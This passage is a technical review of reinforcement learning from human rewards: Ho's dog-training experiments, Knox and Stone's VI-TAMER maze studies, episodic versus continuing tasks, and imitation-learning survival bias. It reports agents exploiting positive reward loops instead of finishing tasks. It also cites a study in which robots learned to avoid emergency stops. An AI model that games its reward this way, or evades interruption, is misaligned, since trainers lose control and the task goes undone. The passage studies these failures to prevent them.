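Ho and colleagues stress that the rewards never reached zero, and that a trainer who wanted to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative. But the falling totals in the table weigh somewhat against their conclusion, because a careful designer of incentives would also withdraw rewards from a learner who has mastered a task. They also acknowledge in the 2015 version that their model of feedback as a message does not fully explain the decline.

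Trainers also varied widely around the average of +0.19. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.2, so many trainers' rewards must still have added up to a clear gain on the loop. The script also tested a loop that runs through the garden, with two moves that nearly everyone punishes. It did not send the dog back along the path after the seven perfect days, so it did not test the loop that trainers had most often left open in Experiment 1b.

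### Learners that exploit the loop

A scripted dog cannot take advantage of a loop, so its trainer never sees the consequences. In Experiment 3, the dogs learned from the feedback. Each of the three versions had 180 trainers, who each taught one learner for ten days of at most ten moves, using five buttons instead of the slider. Ho and colleagues assigned each trainer to one of six learning programs. Four programs maximized the return. Two of these learned by trial and error, and the other two had the map and replanned their whole route after each piece of feedback. In each pair, one program started with high reward estimates for untried moves, which made it explore more. The last two programs treated the feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer had in mind.

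Tests with simulated trainers confirmed that the task was teachable. When the trainers punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backward, and rewarded it only for reaching the house, all six programs learned the route. When the trainers rewarded every correct step, mainly the two signal-reading programs learned it.

Human trainers got results like those of the simulated trainers who rewarded every step. Every kind of learner learned to stay on the path, so people could teach all of them part of the task. But the reward-maximizing dogs often failed to enter the house because they turned around on the last part of the path to collect more rewards. In all three versions, signal-reading dogs were more likely to get home in fewer than seven moves, and their advantage grew over the ten days.

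The planners were better at maximizing reward than the trial-and-error learners, but they got home less often in all three versions, though in one version they improved faster from day to day. Trial-and-error learners sometimes reached the house only because they had not yet discovered the loop. This is a reason not to judge a reward function by how a weak learner behaves under it.

Trainers mostly did not remove the loops once a dog was exploiting them, which is the experiment's most informative result. Ho and colleagues compared the rewards for the first three correct steps and found no difference between trainers of reward-maximizing learners and trainers of signal-reading learners. In every version of the experiment, the rewards fell slowly, by 0.01 to 0.03 a day, at the same rate whichever program the trainer was teaching. In the first version, the planners, which exploited loops best,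 received slightly more reward than the trial-and-error learners.

The trainers could have corrected the problem. The planners' estimate of a move's reward put 90% of the weight on the latest feedback, so one scolding would have erased most of the earlier praise for that move. Kermitbot's slower reward model would have taken much longer to change.

The other two versions tested whether the result depended on the details. In the first version, the dogs moved at random 20% of the time, which might have hidden from trainers what the dogs had learned. The second version removed the random moves, but trainers did not reduce their rewards. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without getting mud on a white carpet. His trainers could only praise or scold him, and their feedback contained loops too.

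### Message or misjudged incentive

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments as communication. Their experiments are good evidence against one alternative, that people competently design rewards for a learner who maximizes the long-run sum of rewards, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations.

People can create a positive circuit even when they intend their rewards as incentives. Randløv and Alstrøm knew that their bicycle agent would maximize the rewards they programmed, yet they ended up rewarding it for riding in circles. Ho and colleagues say that such loops are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning. If experts overlook a loop in a reward function they have written down, an online worker who judges one move at a time could easily overlook one too.

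A trainer might also intend rewards as incentives but assume that the dog cares little about future rewards. For such a learner, with γ near 0, rewarding each correct step is good incentive design, and the 2015 version notes that the two accounts can differ only when the learner cares about future rewards. The questions about what a dog would prefer were meant to settle whether trainers think dogs do. But someone can believe that a dog would choose two scoldings and four praises over nothing, yet doubt that it would walk into the garden and accept a scolding to earn praise several moves later.

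The trainers may also have assumed the dog had its own motives. A real dog gets tired of pacing and may want to go inside. Either would outweigh the reward from a small loop, so feedback that looks careless for an agent that only maximizes reward would be sensible for the dog. Ho and colleagues set such motives to zero in their analysis and leave their effects to future work.

The failure to react in Experiment 3 is harder to explain this way, because trainers could watch the dog turn around in front of the house. But they had at most 100 moves, and a dog that turns back looks much like one that has not yet understood. Trainers who saw it that way may have responded with more encouragement, which would fit both the slightly higher rewards for the planners and the motive that Thomaz and colleagues suggested for Sophie's trainers. The comparison also covered only rewards for correct steps,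 so it would not have shown whether trainers tried to remove the loop by punishing the steps back more harshly. If any did, the punishment was usually too weak to get the dog home.

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical argument for the communication account. A learner who only collects praise should stop the praised behavior when the praise stops, just as an animal gives up a path that no longer leads to honey. But a toddler whose mother encourages her to open a box and then leaves may keep trying until it opens. The paper argues that feedback from another person works best when the learner treats it as information about the value of an action. The dog trainers were in a similar position to the mother, because they expected a bonus for how well the dog did later on its own. The argument explains why people would benefit from using feedback to communicate,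 but it doesn't show whether they intend to.

The two accounts also overlap. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone would choose a shock to mean "correct", so a reward can serve as a message partly because the learner likes it. They expect people to mix the two uses in many settings, though some situations might lead a trainer to think only about incentives.

An agent that adds up human rewards gains from a loop whether the trainer meant the rewards to inform, encourage or bribe it. But the trainer's intention does affect whether better instructions or more practice could get rid of the loops. If trainers had misjudged the incentives, a warning about pacing dogs might be enough. If they are using rewards to send messages, getting rid of the loops would require them to give up a way of teaching that works with people.

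How far the results carry over to other settings is uncertain. All of the dog and child experiments used the same nine tiles and a correct route of four moves. No real pets were shocked, and trainers could give unlimited treats, whereas a real owner has limited treats and patience. The bonus for a well-trained dog was modest, and everyone received it. Ho and colleagues also leave open whether parents build loops that their children learn to exploit. The trainers knew that the dogs and the child were virtual, but the experiments never presented a learner as a robot, and people may teach a robot differently. Not all of Kermitbot's trainers persisted with positive rewards, and most of those whose robot had γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward.

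## What happens to episodic training as the discount factor rises

Trainers adjust their rewards to the agent's behavior, so varying γ during live training also changes the rewards. Knox and Stone therefore ran one study with recorded rewards, which stay the same at every γ, and another with live trainers. In both tasks, only reaching the goal ended an episode.

### Recorded rewards at fifteen values of γ

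The recorded rewards came from an experiment in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), in which 19 people, 15 of them with a computer science background, trained TAMER agents on the mountain car task. A simulated car sits between two steep hills and needs momentum to reach the top of the right-hand one. About every 150 milliseconds, it accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes per agent, and the later study used the rewards they gave to the third.

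Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each of these 19 records and froze it. A new car then learned from the frozen model, with no trainer present, at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. It drove 4,000 episodes, and its score was the average number of steps it needed to reach the top in the last 500. Episodes lasted at most 400 steps, about one minute of driving, so 400 was the worst possible score. The car learned with an extended version of Sarsa(λ), a standard trial-and-error method that estimates the return from each action and corrects the estimate after every move. The extended version also searches up to three moves ahead before it picks an action.

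Scores were best at low values of γ and worsened steeply as γ approached 1. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 reward models led to the worst possible score, and at γ = 1, all of them did. Because the time steps are so short, γ = 0.99 gives this car a horizon of only 15 seconds, a quarter of the longest episode.

The cars with the worst scores had learned to collect reward very well. With all 19 models, the car earned more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With 16 of the models, every γ that produced the worst score also produced more reward than any γ that produced a better score. The other three deviated from this pattern by 15% or less. When Knox and Stone watched the cars for five of the models at γ = 1, each car kept passing through roughly the same states until the time limit. A failed episode lasts longest, so it offers the most steps to earn reward, and a trainer who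 approves of well-timed acceleration may reward every swing of a car that never leaves the valley.

At γ = 1 the cars drove well at first, but after a period that varied from model to model, their performance collapsed to the worst score. They probably drove well at first because the algorithm's return estimates all start at zero. Until those estimates grow, the predicted rewards for the next few moves determine the action, and the car behaves much like the γ = 0 agent that the trainer had taught. Someone who ended the experiment early could have concluded that γ = 1 worked for some of these trainers.

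Replaying recorded rewards keeps each reward model fixed, so differences in the trainers' skill or effort can't explain why the same model gets a car up the hill at one γ and traps it in the valley at another. But it also makes the result hard to apply to live training, because all 19 people had taught an agent at γ = 0. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what such an agent does, so its trainer has no reason to notice the general level of the rewards, which is what makes looping rewarding.

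The trainers' instructions, which Knox and Stone posted alongside *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, encouraged frequent positive rewards. They told trainers to press the key "immediately after behavior you approve of" and said that more frequent feedback improved learning, up to a point. Trainers were also told to watch the finished car for 50 episodes and punish it if it got stuck. That check could reveal where the γ = 0 agent got stuck, but not a loop that would trap only an agent with a long horizon.

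How Knox and Stone fitted the models may have made the loops even more rewarding. They updated the car models only on steps where the trainer gave feedback, whereas Kermitbot's model counts a move without a press as zero. A model fitted mostly to praise will predict praise even for moves that received no feedback.

Knox and Stone point out the mismatch in γ themselves and suspect that trainers would reward an agent with a longer horizon differently. They add that for γ strictly between 0 and 1, another learning algorithm might have found policies with a higher return, so those scores partly reflect the algorithm. The result at γ = 1 doesn't depend on it, since any loop with a net gain is then optimal. (One sentence in the 2014 article places the circling at γ = 0. The 2012 paper shows that γ = 1 is meant.)

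### VI-TAMER, step by step

For the live study, Knox and Stone used Kermitbot and its maze. Their program, which they later named VI-TAMER, combines TAMER's reward model with value iteration, a standard planning method. It has a complete map of the maze, so it can look up where each move leads. It has no information about rewards at the start, when the reward model and all return estimates are zero. Its parts run side by side:

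1. At the start of each move, the program scores the four possible moves from the current cell. The score is the reward that the model predicts for the move, plus γ times the estimated return from the cell it leads to. The robot makes the move with the highest score. There is no random exploration.
2. The program stores the cell and the move with a label of zero.
3. When the trainer presses a key, the program adds each recent move's share of the press to its label, as TAMER does.
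4. Once a move is too old to receive any more credit, the program adjusts the reward model toward its label and deletes the record.
5. Every 20 milliseconds, the program recalculates the estimated return V of all 30 cells from the current reward model R, using the rule

V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s is a cell, a is a move and s′ is the cell that the move leads to.

At γ = 0, the second term is zero and VI-TAMER behaves like the original TAMER. As γ rises, the choice of action depends more on the value iteration in step 5.

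Each such sweep through the maze carries a change in the rewards at least one cell further, so the 40 sweeps between moves are enough to carry it along all 19 moves of the shortest route. A reward for reaching the water can therefore affect the robot's choice at the start cell within one move. The estimates take longer to settle. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so 40 sweeps remove at least 98% of it at γ = 0.9 but are guaranteed to remove only a third at γ = 0.99. This is consistent with the robot lagging a few moves behind changes in the reward model. At γ = 1, the estimates on a positive circuit keep rising for as long as the program runs, while the score for entering the water stays finite.

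The robot plans this well, so poor planning is a weak explanation for the four minutes it spends in the corridors. The remaining explanation is its objective, which combines the trainer's rewards, the value of γ and the rule that rewards stop at the water.

### How many robots reached the water

Knox and Stone recruited 50 trainers through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 10 to each of five values of the discount factor γ. After a practice session, each trainer taught one robot until it had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Five perfect trips take 95 moves, so a robot could make about 200 extra moves and still complete all five. Trainers whose robots ranked in the top half in a later speed test earned 25% more. Before the analysis, Knox and Stone removed 8 of the 50 trainers, mostly because of mistyped codes, incomplete logs or, in three cases, too little feedback.

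A robot counted as fully successful if it reached the water five times. The results appeared as a bar chart, but only the counts in this table fit the reported p-values and group sizes. The last column gives the number of reward models that contained a positive circuit at the end of training.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that reached the water five times | Difference from γ = 0 | Models with a positive circuit |
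|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | p = 0.44 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | p = 0.0325 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | no figure published | no test published | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | p = 0.0006 | 5 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if γ made no difference. Across the γ = 0 and γ = 1 groups, 11 of 17 robots succeeded. If those 11 successes had fallen on the 17 robots at random, all ten robots in the γ = 0 group would have succeeded about once in 1,800 draws. In the corridor example, which used invented rewards, the change from finishing to looping came at γ = 0.82, and here the success rate drops between 0.7 and 0.9.

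### Why the failing robots got more reward

For each trainer, Knox and Stone divided the total positive reward by the total negative reward. At every γ where some robots never reached the water, all of those robots had higher ratios than any robot that did. Someone who knew nothing of positive circuits would expect the opposite. The highest ratio among robots that reached the water fell steadily as γ rose.

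The corridor from the earlier example shows why there should be such a limit. Without a bonus at the goal, pacing is worth more than finishing once the reward for a step forward is more than 5.3 times the punishment for a step back at γ = 0.7, 1.4 times at γ = 0.9 and 1.03 times at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, no forward reward is large enough to make pacing worthwhile. At γ = 0.9, if the trainer punishes each step back by 0.5, the robot finishes when a forward step earns 0.6 and paces when it earns 0.8. The larger reward makes the robot worse because the robot can step back and earn it again. These limits are per step, and Knox and Stone's ratios cover a whole training session, so only the downward trend is comparable.

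Among all 42 trainers, higher γ went with less positive feedback (a rank correlation of −0.54). The correlation was stronger, at −0.76, among those whose robot reached the water at least once. Knox and Stone suggest that generous trainers fail at high γ and drop out of this second group, and that trainers also change their behavior in response to the robot. One trainer, whose robot had γ = 0.9, wrote in the survey afterward that the reward key got "not much response in the robot" and that only the punishment key worked. This is accurate for a corridor with a loop that gives net positive reward, where extra reward for a step forward leaves the robot pacing and a strong enough punishment for the step back stops the pacing.

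At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more reward than punishment, as nearly all earlier trainers of TAMER agents had. At γ = 0.7, five trainers were mostly positive, two were mostly negative and one was evenly split. At γ = 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. Over the whole study, two thirds of trainers were mostly positive. So how positively people reward an agent depends partly on the agent, and earlier studies, which nearly all used short horizons, probably overstate how positive people would be toward a robot with a long horizon.

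The drift toward punishment helped some robots reach the water, though possibly not by teaching them where to go. Knox and Stone write elsewhere in the 2014 article that giving only negative reward is a simple but counterintuitive way to train an agent for this maze. Because reaching the water is the only way to end an episode there, a trainer could have succeeded by punishing everything, without ever indicating the goal.

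### Loops in 35 of 42 reward models

The ratio of reward to punishment is indirect evidence of positive circuits. Because the task had 30 cells with four moves in each, Knox and Stone could also search the reward models for these circuits directly. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). The seven models without one all came from trainers who had given at least 1.6 times as much punishment as reward. But about half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still produced a model with a positive circuit.

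Two other percentages have been published for this result. The preview of experiments in the 2014 article gives 86.6% as the share of trainers who created positive circuits, but no whole number of trainers out of 42 yields that percentage. The 2013 paper by Knox and Stone gives 66.7%. In the 2012 paper, that figure is the share of trainers whose rewards were mostly positive, so it was probably mistaken for the share who created positive circuits. The count of 35 out of 42 is more reliable because it appears in both full reports of the study.

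The figure applies to γ = 1 and is much less informative about lower values, because the check counts any net gain, however small. Even a single move into a wall counts if it picked up a little stray credit from a late key press. The seven models without a loop all came from trainers with γ of 0.7 or more, so every model in the γ = 0 group had one. Yet all ten robots in that group reached the water five times. A positive reward loop does no harm by itself, and the same rewards can still teach the task to an agent that considers only its next move.

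### How far the results reach

The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is large enough to be statistically significant even with groups of ten and seven robots. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 is fragile. If six robots had succeeded at γ = 0.9 instead of five, p would have been 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even the actual p of 0.0325 is above the threshold of about 0.017 that a standard correction for three tests would set.

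Removing trainers could also have distorted the comparison. Six of the eight removed trainers had been assigned to γ = 0.99 or 1. If some of them stopped pressing keys because the robot seemed unresponsive, removing them made the long-horizon groups look better than they were and the reported effect smaller than the true one. But most removals were for clerical reasons, so the uneven split may be due to chance.

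Knox and Stone later repeated the γ = 0 group, in effect, with 20 new trainers in the continuing version of the maze, since an agent that considers only immediate reward behaves the same whether or not its task has an ending. A smaller share of these trainers succeeded than in the original group, where all ten did. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29), and Knox and Stone suggest that the new trainers may have been less able. Either way, the original result was probably lucky, and the gaps in the table may be somewhat too wide.

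Because of the 300-move limit, the study tested whether a person can teach the robot within four minutes. The drift toward negative feedback is a hint that a trainer with more time might have found the loop and used punishment to stop it.

These results all come from one small maze with a single exit. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit near the start so that trainers could no longer succeed by punishing everything. In this version, 16 people taught an episodic VI-TAMER robot at γ = 0.99. Success was again rare, and more positive trainers again tended to do worse, though the correlation was weaker than before (−0.43, p = 0.099).

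A decade later, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of tasks in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They generated 90 small grid worlds and had a program, rather than human trainers, judge which of two short stretches of behavior was better. From these judgments they learned a function that scores each action. One agent always took the highest-scoring action, as an agent at γ = 0 would. A second agent treated the scores as rewards and maximized their sum at γ = 1. The researchers predicted that the second agent would never end the episode if any loop had a positive total reward, and would always end it if every loop had a negative total. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two runs, both agents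 were close to optimal.

This supports the mechanism in many more layouts than Kermitbot's, but the two agents performed alike in 93% of the runs, so the loops seldom affected performance. This may be because the simulated judge scored the right action 0 and every worse action below 0, according to how far it fell short. A loop could then have a positive total only through errors in the learned function. Human trainers give the right action a positive number, which is the likely cause of the loops in 35 of 42 reward models.

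None of these experiments shows that γ = 0 is the best setting. The 2012 paper hypothesized that it would be, but γ = 0.7 did about as well in the live study, with seven successes out of eight. The 2014 article claims only that low values of γ work better than high ones in episodic tasks with a goal.

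## Making the task continuing so that finishing costs nothing

With a goal bonus or a harsher punishment for stepping back, the trainer has to make up for reward that stops at the goal. The designer can instead let the reward continue, as Knox and Stone did in the continuing version of Kermitbot's maze. The water, which is the goal, then has the same return as the start cell instead of a return of zero. Knox and Stone suggest that the task can also be seen as still episodic, with the designer tricking the agent into experiencing it as continuing.

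In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change which policy has the highest return. An agent that maximizes return exactly is therefore affected only by the differences between rewards, not by how generous the trainer is overall.

### The corridor again

The corridor trainer still gives +1 for a step toward the goal and −0.5 for a step back. The table shows returns from the last cell before the goal.

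| γ | Entering the goal, episodic task | Always moving forward, continuing task | Stepping back and forth forever, either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 24.6 |

The loop is worth what it was before, but finishing is now worth 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always moves forward gets +1 on every step, the largest reward in the corridor, so no other behavior can have a higher return at any γ below 1.

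Whether the agent now prefers to finish depends on how the trainer treats steps back. Suppose the trainer also gives +1 for walking back along the path, much as 16 of the 39 dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' study rewarded any step onto a path tile. Pacing and finishing then have the same discounted return, 1/(1 − γ), so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Any extra reward for arriving, however small, breaks the tie in favor of the goal as long as γ is above 0. In the episodic corridor with the same trainer, the bonus would have to exceed 99 at γ = 0.99.

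In a continuing task, an agent can still prefer a loop to finishing. The route to the goal is now a circuit too, 19 moves long in the longer corridor, and with a long horizon it competes with every other circuit on average reward per move. For example, a trainer might stop praising the first 16 moves once the robot has mastered them, give +1 for each of the last three, and ignore steps back. The whole route then averages 0.16 per move, while stepping back and forth just before the goal averages 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 49.7 from the last cell and finishing is worth 15.4. The trainer would have to punish the step back by about 0.7 to get the robot to finish.

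Knox and Stone wrote in their 2013 paper that positive human reward "should not" cause the same problem in a continuing task, but changed this to "may not" in their 2014 article. The second wording is more accurate, because a continuing task cancels the effect of a constant added to every reward, but not the effect of praise given unevenly.

### Five groups of trainers in the continuing maze

To test the change with people, Knox and Stone repeated the live study with the same maze, VI-TAMER program and five values of γ. They recruited 25 trainers per value, and after filtering, 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 remained at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Training now lasted up to ten trips to the water or 450 moves, but for comparison they scored only the first five trips within the first 300 moves.

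Success rates were similar at every γ below 1 and highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots (83%) reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 (70%) at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 (52%) at γ = 1. The only pairwise difference close to significance was between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 (p = 0.057). Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 group as the first known case of an agent with a long horizon learning successfully from a live trainer's rewards. A rerun with 22 new trainers gave similar results.

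The lower success at γ = 1 was expected, because infinite returns can't be used to rank policies in a continuing task. About half of these robots succeeded anyway, probably because of the planning method. Value iteration's estimates are always finite. After many sweeps, each estimate is roughly the total reward over the same number of future moves, so a route that collects reward quickly still gets a higher estimate than one that collects it slowly.

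This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. Knox and Stone ran the two studies at different times with different people and published no test between them. Fisher's exact test on their counts gives p = 0.43 for the two versions at γ = 0.9 (5 of 10 against 14 of 20) and p = 0.10 at γ = 1 (1 of 7 against 12 of 23). The case for the continuing version rests more on how success changed with γ. It fell steeply as γ rose in the episodic maze, but did not fall until γ reached 1 in the continuing maze. Even in the continuing maze, finding no significant difference between groups of about 20 does not show that they are equal, since a test of that size would usually miss a gap of 15 percentage points.

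The link between positive reward and failure disappeared in the continuing maze. In the episodic maze, the robots that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of positive to negative reward. In the continuing maze, a higher ratio went with more success at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, with rank correlations above 0.59. At γ = 0.99 and 1, the correlation was still positive but not significant. These correlations don't show that praise caused the success, because a robot that does well also gives its trainer more to praise.

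Successful trainers' rewards also no longer became more negative as γ rose. Among trainers whose robots reached the water all five times, the correlation between γ and the reward ratio was −0.06 (p = 0.66) for γ below 1. It was significant (−0.32, p = 0.005) only with the γ = 1 group included. Based on these results, Knox and Stone recommend that an agent either use a short horizon or treat its task as continuing whenever a trainer might want to teach it to reach a goal.

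### What an ending is worth

A designer can get the same result without moving the robot by giving the absorbing state a return equal to the expected return from a fresh start. The move into the water is then worth its own reward plus γ times that return, as in the continuing maze. Equivalently, the designer can treat the absorbing state as giving a constant reward forever. In the corridor, the start is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, so the constant is +1 per step. Knox and Stone did not test this version separately, but they find it more natural than a return of zero, since an animal that finishes one activity is usually free to find reward in another.

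Making the task continuing does not by itself favor good endings over bad ones. In the earlier example, with a pit one move from the start and water 19 moves away, a robot in the episodic task that gets −1 for every move jumps into the pit. If both endings lead back to the start, the robot gets −1 per move forever on either route, for a return of −100. Its choice then depends on the trainer's reactions to the pit and the water.

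Real robots take time to get back to the start, and this time should count. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) credits White (2017) with a framework that treats an episodic task as a continuing one with a variable discount factor. The episodic and continuing versions of the corridor then differ only in the discount on the step from the goal to the start, which is 0 in the first and 0.99 in the second.

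The discount on that step can also take a value in between. In the 19-move corridor, a fresh start is worth at least 37.1 even to an agent that intends to loop later. Finishing is therefore better than looping if the discount is above 0.64, because 1 + 0.64 × 37.1 is about 24.6, the value of looping. At γ = 0.99 per move, finishing is better as long as the trip back takes no more than 44 unrewarded moves, or 35 seconds for Kermitbot.

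Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, show that the same calculation matters on a real vehicle. Their one-tenth-scale car learns to drive fast around an indoor track, and a separate controller backs it away from the wall after a crash. Its reward is its speed minus a penalty for crashing. Standard algorithms treat a crash as an ending, with zero return afterward, although the car is driving again a few seconds later. Honda and colleagues call the lost return a hidden collision penalty because it does not appear in the reward function. It equals the value of driving after recovery, discounted by the time until then, so it is larger when the car recovers faster. As in a positive circuit, the agent earns positive rewards and loses all future ones at an ending. This makes the car avoid crashes it should sometimes risk, just as it makes a looping agent avoid the goal.

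Their repair values a crash at the return from the recovered position, discounted by the actual recovery time. On a simulated copy of their track, the car scored 139.7 on average with this method and 52.9 when crashes counted as endings. It scored only 11.1 when the recovery time was ignored, because it drove as if recovery were instantaneous and crashed in every test run. The method helped on all three simulated tracks, but only when combined with a second change, subtracting the average reward. With a different learning algorithm, it improved the score on two tracks and lowered it on the third.

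The value of an ending can also affect whether an agent seeks it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) studies simulated agents that die when they run out of energy, and treats the terminal state's value as the penalty for dying. It argues that a designer cannot choose this penalty freely, because the model's preferences already imply it. When the penalty was large enough to rank the energy levels correctly, the agent stopped seeking death and still explored.

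### Survival bias in imitation learning

Programs that learn by imitation have a version of this problem, even though no person gives them rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that the classifier labels as the expert's. A common formula is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the expert made the move. This reward is always positive, while an ending conventionally earns nothing.

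*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through an example with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A second agent goes back from the second state to the first once before it finishes. A well-trained classifier gives the step back a reward near zero, since the expert never makes it, but the detour lets the agent repeat the expert's first move and collect that reward again. At γ = 0.99, the detour lowers the agent's return only if the reward for the first move is less than 2% of the reward for the last. With the best possible classifier, the ratio is 63%, so the agent that loops gets a higher return than the expert. That ratio implies that the detour gives a higher return at any γ above about 0.73. If the goal led back to the first state, finishing would be better at every γ, because finishing and stepping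 back would lead to the same state and finishing would earn more.

Kostrikov and colleagues train the classifier to learn a reward for being finished. They mark absorbing states with an extra input and show the classifier the endings of both the expert's and the agent's episodes. The absorbing state then looks like expert behavior if the expert reaches the goal quickly, and unlike it if the expert avoids falling. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible, using demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no correction, the arm failed completely even after 600 demonstrations. With learned rewards for endings, it quickly learned the tasks.

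They also tested the positive constant by itself. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with rewards from a frozen, untrained classifier that scored every move the same. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration, because a constant positive reward per step teaches it not to fall. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learner has understood what the expert was doing.

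The same bias made a simulated lunar lander hover at its target from some starting positions instead of landing, as *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, shows that the bias can depend on the implementation. Two implementations of one imitation method matched the expert when the episode should continue but did worse than random when it should end. A third succeeded when the episode should end and failed when it should continue. Reward formulas that are always negative cause the opposite error. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that in simple tasks they can get an agent to finish even when the classifier has learned nothing.

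Designers still choose the sign of the rewards by hand when they know whether ending means success or failure. To stop robots from "staying alive" in tasks that end in success, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward, so that no step earns a positive one. Walking robots need the reverse, so *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a positive constant at every step to discourage early endings. Both methods work because the designer knows in advance whether ending is good, a judgment Knox and Stone had left to the trainer.

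### Time limits and emergency stops

A time limit may end an episode where the task itself would continue. Designers cut training into short episodes so that the agent starts from many different states, and many algorithms then treat the cutoff as an absorbing state with a return of zero. Pardo and colleagues argue that if the agent really has only that much time, its input should include the time left. If the limit exists only for training, they argue, the algorithm should account for the rewards expected after the cutoff by adding γ times the estimated return from the last state to the final reward.

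They illustrate the second case with a small grid in which reaching one corner earns a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner earns 20, each move subtracts 1, and an episode lasts three moves. A standard agent learns to head for the nearer corner. An agent that also counts the rewards it expects after the cutoff learns to go to the 50 corner from anywhere, though no training episode lasts long enough to get there from far away. With the same correction, a simulated Hopper robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed the benefit on other simulated walkers.

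The correction does not help against positive circuits, and it can make them worse. If the corridor agent counts rewards past its 400-step limit at γ = 1, the loop again has infinite value instead of 100. Pardo and colleagues saw a one-state circuit at γ = 1, when a Hopper agent that was not given the remaining time learned to stand still and collect its bonus for staying upright.

An ending can also change behavior without any reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) trains robots that a person can halt with an emergency stop. When the training algorithm marked each stop as a true ending, the robot learned to avoid being stopped, even though the experimenters had set the additional reward for a stop to zero, and its success at the task collapsed. Treating the stop as a cutoff and still counting the next state's value avoided this. A trainer who halts a robot to reposition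 it may therefore punish it unintentionally.

When an agent's future does end, counting rewards beyond that point is a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the most common bug in calculating returns and gives a short program that checks for it. That program would flag Knox and Stone's repair as an error. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) found that a learner that ignores the future lost to failure overestimates its prospects, and that correcting for this improves both survival and goal-reaching. Whether an ending should have a future value of zero depends on what happens to the agent afterward. Kermitbot always gets another trip, so zero is the wrong value for reaching the water.

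### When a harmless constant does harm

The proof shows that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task, but it doesn't show that an algorithm will find that policy. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They turned standard episodic benchmarks into continuing ones by treating each reset as an ordinary step with a penalty.

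In the continuing version, the agents no longer put avoiding resets above everything else. With the widely used algorithm SAC, a simulated humanoid trained on the continuing version earned 8.0 reward per step and fell 164 times in 10,000 steps, while one trained on the episodic version earned 6.2 and fell about once. The penalty for each fall was only 10, so the first humanoid did better by its own objective despite falling more often. A designer who wants the humanoid to stay on its feet has to set a penalty that reflects this, because a fall no longer ends the episode and cuts off future reward.

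Wan and colleagues then added 100 to every reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but performance fell in 59 of 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though some of the drops were within the noise. In the humanoid task with resets, three of the four algorithms ended up worse than random actions. At γ = 0.99, the added 100 raises the return from every state by 10,000. A neural network has to learn this large number separately for each state, and its errors hide the small differences between good and bad actions. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward almost entirely removed the problem.

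The added 100 is far larger than the constant of roughly 0.3 per action from Sophie's trainers. VI-TAMER updates all the cells of the maze equally often, so a constant affects every cell almost equally. An agent that updates some states much more often than others lacks this protection, because the constant builds up first in the states it has already visited.

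## Loops that return when the agent plans only near where it is

VI-TAMER can update every cell equally often only because the maze is tiny. The maze has 30 cells with four moves each, which makes 120 cell-move pairs, so 40 sweeps between moves come to 4,800 updates every 0.8 seconds. A task whose state is ten numbers with ten possible values each has ten billion states. At the same speed and with four moves per state, one sweep would take 77 days.

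An agent in a larger task therefore has to choose which states to update, and many common algorithms concentrate on the ones near the agent. Knox and Stone call this local bias. Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), two standard trial-and-error methods, update the states the agent passes through. Monte Carlo tree search updates states the agent could soon reach. This is usually a sensible use of computing time, because an agent can ignore much of a large task.

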